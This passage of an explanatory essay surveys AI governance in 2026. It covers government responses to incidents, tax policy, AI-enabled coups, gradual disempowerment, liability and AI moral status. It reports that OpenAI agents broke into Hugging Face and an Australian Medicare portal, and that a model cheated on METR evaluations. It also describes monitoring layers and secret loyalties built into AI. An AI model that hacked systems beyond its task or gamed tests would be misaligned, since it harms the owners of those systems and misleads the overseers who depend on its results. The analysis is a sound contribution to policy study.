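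Defenders of a high standard of evidence have good answers too. By the 1960s tobacco companies were disputing evidence of harm that already existed, but there is still little evidence for some of the dangers people fear from AI. The paperwork that process rules require also takes up the time of understaffed regulators, although Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. Companies may satisfy the rules with vague reports that reveal little. Evidence-seeking rules also go through the same slow legislatures as any others.

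The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry of AI models, for monitoring and for incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the article doesn't say how regulators should bring these about. They add that five of its authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the article did not specify those ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

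Evidence-seeking rules would help more with some questions than with others. Requiring employers to report their use of AI could do much to separate its effects from those of remote work. Requiring OpenAI to give evaluators full access would have made METR's work more independent, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from cheating. When a type of disaster has never happened, there are no incidents to report, so governments will have to rely on tests and judgement.

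### When experts disagree

Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, so they can evidently agree on a description of the evidence while disagreeing about what governments should do with it. Leaving recommendations out of a report makes such agreement easier, but officials must then make the contested judgement themselves.

Disagreement also makes it hard for officials to learn whether their decisions were right. Suppose hiring of young people falls, a government subsidises training for new graduates, and a year later more of them are getting office jobs. Economists who blame AI for the fall may credit the subsidy, while those who blame remote work may credit companies that have called staff back to the office. If the government had done nothing and hiring had fallen further, it could have cited one study as evidence that AI was not responsible, and its critics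 could have cited another as evidence that AI was.

She would learn more by asking both groups in advance which results would change their minds. For instance, remote work could hardly explain a continuing fall in hiring of young bank tellers and receptionists at firms that were using more AI. If junior hiring recovered at firms that brought staff back to the office but kept using AI just as much, the AI explanation would look much weaker.

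## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Stating in advance what would change one's mind also helps with disputes about governments. Before 2026, two writers on AI risk made opposite predictions about how governments would react to alarming news about AI. In 2026 governments received a warning about one model and learned of two break-ins by AI agents, so the predictions can now be compared with how governments have reacted so far.

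### Two predictions

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected governments to do little after a "warning shot", an event that reveals a danger before the worst happens. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he used the Covid-19 pandemic as a test case. Some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he judged that campaigners against this research had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments could not agree to ban it after a pandemic, Soares reasoned, they would not manage to agree on AI, since only a few researchers wanted the virus work to continue, whereas enormous economic interests favour rapid AI development.

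Readers of Soares's post objected that the pandemic was a single case. The American government had prepared for the Y2K computer bug, helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War and paid to track asteroids. In some of these cases it acted before anything went wrong.

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, made the opposite prediction in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". President Biden had just issued an order on AI safety, Britain had held its summit at Bletchley Park, and Congress had held hearings, all while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more powerful. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the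 most powerful models.

Critics replied that campaigners had worked hard for these policies, so the policies didn't show what governments would do on their own. But China had regulated deepfakes and generative AI even though fears of an AI catastrophe had less influence there.

Barnett also recalled an older disagreement that resembles the events of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn had imagined a future in which a medical AI model hacks a large computing cluster and the public soon forgets the incident, as it forgets oil spills. Stefan Schubert expected a stronger reaction, because the harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

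### Mythos and Hugging Face

Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 described an ability and reported no damage. Trahan and Obernolte started on a bill the day of the warning and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the order as "seemingly" a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

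The White House responded within about two months, but with a scheme that is voluntary for companies. Congress was considering a stronger measure, which Trahan was still rewriting in November.

The second case began with actual damage, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood did not publish detailed accounts until 26 August.

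In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. OpenAI also temporarily paused some of its training.

Two and a half months after the attack, it was still affecting debates in Washington and, as the third case shows, in Canberra, contrary to Hobbhahn's forecast that such an incident would be quickly forgotten.

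### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly news of the incident spread, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays a Guardian Australia report of a meeting on 1 September.

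| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, and nobody raises the breach | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
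| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 144 |

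(Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), which makes the wait for OpenAI's email 84 days.)

The government could not respond to the breach until it knew about it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. These delays account for 92 of the 144 days before the government accepted the review, or almost two-thirds. Better information would have helped far more here than with the EU's compute threshold, where officials had known about the problem all along.

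That share will shrink, because accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. If the new rules took effect at the end of that year, about 560 days after the breach, the missing information would account for a sixth of the total delay.

Sending the email also did not inform the agency right away, because it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers once needed about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now need about ten hours (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). If he is right, an attacker who had found the same flaw could have used it before anyone at the agency opened the message.

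OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI (White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts. He also said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and had just told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*). If OpenAI's account is accurate, public embarrassment changed the company's conduct well before any law could.

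### What Australia decided

The agent had not broken any current Australian law, and OpenAI had no duty to report the agent's actions. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government has promised a new regulator that can test models independently and impose large penalties. Companies will have to report breaches within a set time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Officials are considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Head Topics reports that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government.

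Compared with the American cases, this was a strong response to what Albanese called a minor incident. One reason may be that the government was the victim, so ministers could easily see why the breach mattered. The remedy was also obvious, since a company had kept quiet for weeks and a reporting duty would forbid that. The companies most affected weren't fighting it either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting of breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The criminal offence and the regulator's penalties will be a harder test, because companies have more reason to oppose them.

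### Washington's voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal officials to use it the same day.

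The accord fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor checks it independently.
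- A committee of independent board members reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The government has no formal way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

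On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed that each would have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company's board committee "will aim to" meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four months from signing to working controls would be much faster than most legislation. But each company hires its own auditor, so auditors have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep their clients.

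The accord would not count as a substantive response by Liu's standard because it changes no enforceable duty, but the Federal Trade Commission's investigation would. Baker Botts expects the investigation to force executives to testify and hand over documents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of a new federal task force on AI, which is considering whether existing liability law can apply to AI companies. As of October, the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its conclusions are due early in 2027.

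Ferguson has warned that large companies could use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A regulator who holds that view may study an incident closely and still oppose a new law.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, and the Chinese one keeps the word "AI" where the American one uses "SI".

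Such a channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in is not a deliberate attack. But before the leaders met again in November, outsiders did not know what would count as an "incident" or who would answer the call (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

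Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told other leaders he opposed global rules for AI, as EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

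A communication channel is easier to agree on than a limit on AI because neither side has to give anything up. It would help the two governments share information faster, but it wouldn't determine what either should do with that information.

### Which responses the incidents caused

A measure that follows an incident may have been adopted even without it. Three checks help to show whether the incident led to the measure: whether work on the measure began before the incident, whether it addresses what went wrong, and whether the officials responsible cite the incident as a reason. None is conclusive, since politicians can use a widely discussed incident to justify an old plan.

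Baker Botts links the increased pressure from federal agencies to the recent break-ins, especially the one at Hugging Face. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have widened it.

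Two Californian proposals also predate the incidents. SB 813 would let private bodies certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state. Legislators introduced both in February 2025, more than a year before the warning about Mythos. The events of 2026 therefore did not prompt either bill, though they could have changed the bills' chances of passing.

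| Response | Already under way? | Probable effect of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| June order on examining models before release | No clear sign of it | Mythos plausibly prompted it |
| FRONTIER Act | The dispute over state AI laws was, but this bill was not | Mythos prompted the first draft |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Yes, before OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face may have widened it |
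| Hawley's inquiry | No | Hugging Face prompted it |
| White House accord | No clear sign of it | The break-ins plausibly shaped the promise to stop models hacking |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The dialogue probably was | The break-ins made a channel look more useful |
| Australian reporting duty and regulator | Partly, since the government was already interested in an AI law | The Medicare breach brought the promise forward and shaped it |
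| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, since February 2025 | Not the origin of either |

The entry on the US–China dialogue is based on limited evidence. Both governments called the November meeting the "next exchange", which suggests they had already begun talking.

The incidents seem to have mainly influenced investigations, voluntary promises and plans for future laws. None of these government responses had put a new, binding duty on AI developers into force by early December, eight months after the warning about Mythos.

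Barnett was right that politicians would pay attention, and they did so after incidents that killed nobody. His forecast about rules against deception runs until 2035, so it is too early to call it wrong. Soares has been more accurate so far about binding limits, at least in the United States. But he was writing about coordination on the scale of a worldwide ban, and three fairly small incidents are a weak test of what governments would do after a disaster. A commitment like Australia's would hardly impress him, because he doubts that ordinary regulation comes close to solving the problem.

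### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In the summer of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, the head of a think tank that briefs officials on AI risk argued that the main obstacle to safer AI is now a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. He discloses that his organisation does the kind of work he wants more of, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

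He uses "political will" to mean the beliefs of the perhaps 100 to 1,000 people who make, enforce and explain policy. An official will act only if somebody explains the danger to her, she believes it, and she cares enough to put it ahead of other work. He says the senior officials he meets have typically never had a serious conversation about the subject. He cites a count of 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023.

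He also points to precautions that experts recommend but governments have not required. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. The American government's AI plan mentions such checks, but they are still not compulsory. Another study of their merits would probably not change that. He cites an estimate that the United States has 3.6 AI governance researchers for every person trying to persuade policymakers. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three persuaders for each researcher.

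Mythos is his main example of striking evidence that failed. It helped him raise cybersecurity in meetings with ministers' staff, but the conversation usually went no further. Some officials suspected Anthropic of exaggerating to sell its product, and he had to assure them that the trend was real even if the company was good at marketing. Most of the officials he met remained unconcerned about the dangers he considers worst, such as engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

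His account is based on his own meetings, where he hoped to persuade people, and it supports a narrower conclusion than his headline. He concedes that Mythos and a later meeting between Anthropic and the White House may together have raised awareness of cyber risks more than all the campaign groups combined. Officials seem to have learned about the danger Mythos demonstrated without drawing the wider lesson he wanted. They may have lacked imagination, or they may have reasonably treated Mythos as evidence about one kind of risk.

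Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, offers an explanation in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She was alarmed immediately when she first saw a computer hold a conversation, because she had spent years working out what that would mean. She compares this preparation to setting up a long row of dominoes, which the event then tipped over. She argues that the same news has little effect on someone who hasn't done that thinking. The Australian case fits her explanation fairly well, since people already understood why a break-in was bad and what a company should do after causing one.

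This kind of preparation takes time. The think-tank head cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing, so he wants officials to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests that one session can do more than he expects, but those mayors left with a letter they could send the following week.

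The Medicare breach doesn't fit his division between will and research very well. For almost three months, the Australian government had no plain report of what OpenAI's agent had done, and neither an academic study nor political will could have made up for that. He might answer that governments with more will would have made such reports compulsory years ago. Casper and colleagues did recommend incident reporting before any of these incidents.

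### Acting early and getting it wrong

More political will helps only if governments use it to make good rules. The think-tank head attributes the main objection to Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy. Ball takes very powerful AI seriously but fears that rushing to act would lock in bad rules. He also doubts the American government's competence and motives, so he thinks light regulation is safer until the evidence is stronger.

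Barnett had a similar worry. Although he expected regulation to come, he feared hasty AI rules more than indifference. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned breaking the digital locks on films, music and software, even for people who weren't infringing any copyright. Some critics say this discouraged research on encryption and may have made computers less secure, while doing little to reduce piracy.

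The think-tank head replies that the disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance that AI takes control from people is close to 50%, as he believes it may be, then a clumsy rule does little harm compared with doing nothing. He adds that waiting doesn't keep policy free of partisanship or mistakes, because AI is already a partisan subject and the present rules are already flawed.

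His reply works only for readers whose estimate is close to his. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand has much more reason to worry about the harm a bad law could do. His reply also assumes that an early rule would reduce the danger, but a rule that swamped a small regulator with paperwork might not.

The objection has less force against rules that are easy to reverse, such as Australia's planned reporting duty. If the reporting deadline proved too short, the government could lengthen it. Australia is also considering a rule that would be harder to reverse, a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. This is riskier because lawmakers would first have to say what a careful developer should have prevented, and nobody has much experience of that yet. The government has promised the reporting duty, but so far it has only asked officials to work out options for the offence.

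## Governance problems that remain even if AI is safe and not misused

Even if every AI system did what its user intended and nobody used one to commit a crime, governments would still have to decide how to share the income AI produces and how to stop a few people from gaining too much power. They would also have to decide who pays when an AI agent causes a loss and whether AI systems themselves deserve any protection.

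### Income and public revenue

Governments raise much of their money from taxing people's work. About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes supply about 36% of the total and individual income tax about 49%, and roughly four-fifths of that income tax comes from wages and retirement income. In Britain, income tax and national insurance bring in almost half of tax receipts, compared with around 11% from corporation tax and around 4% from capital gains tax, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

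If companies replace workers with AI, income shifts from workers to the owners of companies and machines, and governments often tax owners' income at lower rates. The table shows an invented country with a national income of 100, a 30% tax on labour income and a 15% tax on capital income.

| | At first | Labour's share falls to 50% | Labour's share falls and the economy grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
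| Labour income | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 22.5 | 27 |

Without growth, tax revenue falls from 24% to 22.5% of national income, just as more people need unemployment benefits and retraining. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital from 15% to 18%, although some companies might then invest less or move abroad.

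Growth could also make up the loss. The economy would have to grow by about 7% for revenue to return to 24, but by 20% for workers' total income to return to 60, so the government's budget could recover well before workers' incomes did. Even if workers' total income recovered, some workers could still be earning much less than before while others earned more.

Nobody knows whether labour's share will fall this far. A fall of ten points would be a break with history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the share has stayed around 60% of American national income for over a century, though Korinek and Lockwood report a decline in recent decades. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that the worry about the tax base is overstated and advises governments not to change their taxes on the assumption that labour income will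 decline.

If governments do need new taxes, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing what people consume rather than the machines that produce it. They would accept a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, if it applied only to consumers. If businesses also had to pay it, a farm, a food factory and a supermarket that all used AI would each pass the tax on, and shoppers would in effect pay it three times. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.)

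OpenAI's proposals partly overlap with this advice. The company wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing unusually high profits, such as those of a monopoly. But OpenAI also suggests a possible tax on automated labour, which could, depending on its design, discourage the investment that Korinek and Lockwood want to protect.

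A simple sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's consumption, measured as income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount consumed, or using the revenue to help those who lose out.

The approach would also fail if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested almost all their earnings in more data centres and power plants. There would be few wages, little consumption and hardly any taxable profit. For this distant case, Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxation as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut now and how many to leave growing. The best tax rate depends on how much more people value having money now than later.

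American politicians made several proposals in 2026 to give the public a stake in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares to a public fund (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'*). The fund would pay dividends and help finance housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a national fund with a major stake in the AI economy, partly to support displaced workers (CBS News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*).

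Two bills reported in September rely on regular taxes instead. One would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The other, from Senator Mark Kelly, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

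One advantage of a public fund is that its income rises and falls with AI's success. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but fewer people will have lost their jobs. An American fund would not help workers in other countries, but a country without large AI companies could still tax the AI services its residents buy.

### Governing without people's cooperation

A ruler who wants to do something unpopular needs soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and clerks to go along with it. They can refuse, work slowly, leak documents or change sides. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters. If obedient AI systems did these people's jobs, the ruler would no longer need their consent.

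Suppose a president orders ten army units to shut down an elected parliament, and each unit independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only about 11%. If a single AI system operates all ten units and always follows the president's orders, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders' choices aren't independent because they influence each other, but that influence can also encourage resistance if one of them refuses.

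*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could insist on AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Somebody at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that the army buying the system doesn't notice. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

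Using AI to carry out a coup is misuse, but a government could make a later coup easier without meaning to. It might replace soldiers with drones to save lives, and officials with AI to save money. A later government would inherit an army and a civil service that obey whoever controls the software. Making AI more reliably obedient wouldn't solve this problem, and could make it worse.

One remedy is to have AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power, but somebody has to decide when they should refuse. Forethought gives the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president. If it refuses whenever it has slight doubts about an order, it may block lawful decisions. If it refuses only when it is certain, a president with clever lawyers could probably create enough doubt to make it comply.

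Power can also shift through ordinary business. Capital ownership is much more unequal than income, so if most income comes from capital, people without it will find it hard to catch up through work. Gaps between countries can also widen. Forethought calculates that if the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. Faster growth would produce such gaps sooner.

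Davidson and colleagues want independent checks for secret loyalties and rules that give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Forethought also favours spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. Some of these measures conflict with safety. For example, restricting access to a model like Mythos helps keep it from criminals but also leaves powerful AI in fewer hands.

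Existing AI rules do little about these problems. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover defence, labour-market disruption or the concentration of power. The White House accord of September 2026 aims mainly to catch models that misbehave, so a model that obeyed a power-hungry boss might pass every check.

### Losing influence gradually

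Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if there is no coup and no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever functioned without human labour.

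People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas expect to be paid, and most customers have money because they work too. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would increasingly serve whoever still had money, and those customers might be other AI-run businesses that need electricity and chips.

People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy of 100 grows to 1,000, while household spending rises from 70 to 140. Households can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%. Many people would happily accept that, but they would regret it if AI companies later outbid them for land or energy, because they would have little economic power left to object with.

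Competition makes this hard to prevent. A company whose managers check every decision may lose customers to one that leaves the decisions to AI. Even managers who understand the long-term danger may have to do the same or go out of business.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them. This limited the harm it could do. If AI systems also create and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it damages.

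Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023, often called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and companies trained later models on text that included them. Models from other companies now readily behave like Sydney when given a few lines of instruction. The harm so far has been small, and it was people who posted the original conversations, but the pattern has persisted partly because AI systems reproduce it so easily.

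States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Because these governments need less from their citizens, they can more easily ignore them.

This is a problem for the proposals to share AI's income. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone a dividend would protect people from poverty, but it would also make them depend on the state while the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The economy would serve people only as long as the government chose to make it.

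Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has a large oil fund and a secure democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people's earnings. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most have stopped working, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need their children's work. Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost no one works, so we don't know how much protection the vote alone would give.

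*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs may not let that progress continue. CFG thinks forecasters underrate public resistance, and mentions the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors over AI. Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance, as tobacco companies did for decades. But tobacco companies eventually lost many of those battles, so companies won't necessarily succeed.

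Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could measure AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue progressively, and people could use AI delegates to argue for their interests. Measurement could help a lot, because a slow loss of human influence is easy to miss. But a country that limited AI might fall behind one that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss altogether.

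### Who answers for an AI agent

AI agents can cause losses while doing what their users want. Suppose 50,000 people looking for a flat each tell an agent to apply for anything suitable the moment it appears. The requests crash a small property company's website, and the company loses a week of business. No user intended harm, and no single agent would have caused a noticeable problem. The company could ask the users or the firms that sell the agents to pay, or it could bear the loss itself.

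Anyone investigating what AI agents did would first have to find out whose agents they were. People can trace a car to its owner by its number plate, and Forethought asks whether they will have a similar way to trace an agent's actions to its user. Tracing would help victims, but it could also let governments or companies follow what a person's agent reads and buys. Website owners may also want visitors to prove that they are human, which could mean showing identification to read the news.

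Courts or legislatures will have to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm, as the landlord's agent did when it threatened the wrong family. They will also have to decide when a deal negotiated by two agents binds people who never read it, and which country's law applies to agents that work across borders. Forethought asks whether a country should have to hand over a rogue agent that crosses into its territory, but a handover might achieve little because software is so easy to copy.

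In late 2026, the American task force on AI and the Australian officials considering a criminal offence were still working on their answers. The early choices they make may last. Forethought points out that early technical standards and Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, still shape the internet.

### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

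If an AI system can suffer, its interests matter as well as its owner's wishes. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as a dog's do. Scientists don't know which physical or computational features make something conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether moral status depends on consciousness.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings won't settle the question, even if a regulator collects millions of answers, because developers train each system in what to say about itself. According to Forethought, companies selling AI companions have a reason to make them seem to have feelings, whether or not they do, while companies selling AI workers have a reason to train them to deny having feelings or to say that they enjoy serving.

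Ignoring AI suffering and protecting AI systems that feel nothing could both be serious mistakes. Forethought compares the danger of the first to factory farming, where breeders have made chickens grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s and the chickens have no say. In the second case, people would give up money and freedom for no benefit.

Governments would have to decide what welfare protections and rights AI systems should have. Welfare rules might limit the kinds of AI systems that companies may build. AI systems might also be given the right to shut themselves down, own property, earn wages or sue. Rules made for humans could fit AI systems badly. For example, if each copy of an AI system had one vote, a system in a town of 10,000 voters could win every election by making 10,001 copies of itself.

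An AI system with property rights may have less reason to deceive people or seize power, because it can earn and own things lawfully. But if millions of AI systems owned property, people's share of the economy could shrink faster, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Forethought suggests starting with research and modest design rules that don't require agreement about which systems are conscious, rather than having governments grant as many rights as possible. For example, a law could require that any AI system capable of feeling be able to express its interests honestly and refuse some tasks, though it would still need a way to decide which systems it covers. A ban on simulating a living person without consent avoids that difficulty, because it protects the person as well as any conscious copy.

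In 2025 Forethought found that digital beings would by default have no legally protected rights, and that almost nobody had worked out what suitable protections would look like. It is still undecided whether any AI system has moral status, what evidence would show it, and what governments should do while they remain unsure.

### Many problems at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that many problems of this size could arise together if AI takes over researchers' work and compresses a century of progress into a decade. Many of these problems would not be about AI itself, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. Their examples include new weapons and competition for resources in space.

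If the events of 1925–2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

Problems are harder to handle when they arrive close together. Suppose a parliamentary committee needs two years to deal with each of ten problems. If they arrive evenly over a century, the committee is busy for a fifth of the time. If they all arrive within a decade, it can finish only five by the end of that decade, even if every member knows all about the others.

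A committee could use AI to prepare reports faster, but some delays come from fixed procedures. Forethought gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and better analysis would not have shortened that notice period. A key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

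"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't predict such a compressed decade, but even a milder version would strain governments. If the ten problems arrived over 15 years, the same committee would fall five years behind.

### Whether preparation can wait

One objection to preparing now is that future AI could solve many of these problems better than people can today. Governments could concentrate on making AI safe first and, if the systems reliably do what people want, ask them for help with taxes or liability later. Forethought accepts this argument for some work, such as searching for new medicines by hand, which may be a poor investment if AI will soon do it far faster.

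For other problems, AI's help could come too late. A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before anyone has AI good enough to design a remedy, and the group would then control the better AI when it arrived. International agreements made too early can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and Forethought expected major new agreements around 2027, possibly before anyone has superhuman advice on what to put in them.

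Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of developing far superior AI first. If the winner takes everything, each country has an even chance of getting all of the gains or none. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20%, each can still expect half on average, but neither risks getting nothing. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to sign. Each must also believe that the other would keep its promise after winning, which Forethought admits is very hard to arrange. The bargain could also fail if both governments feel sure they will win.

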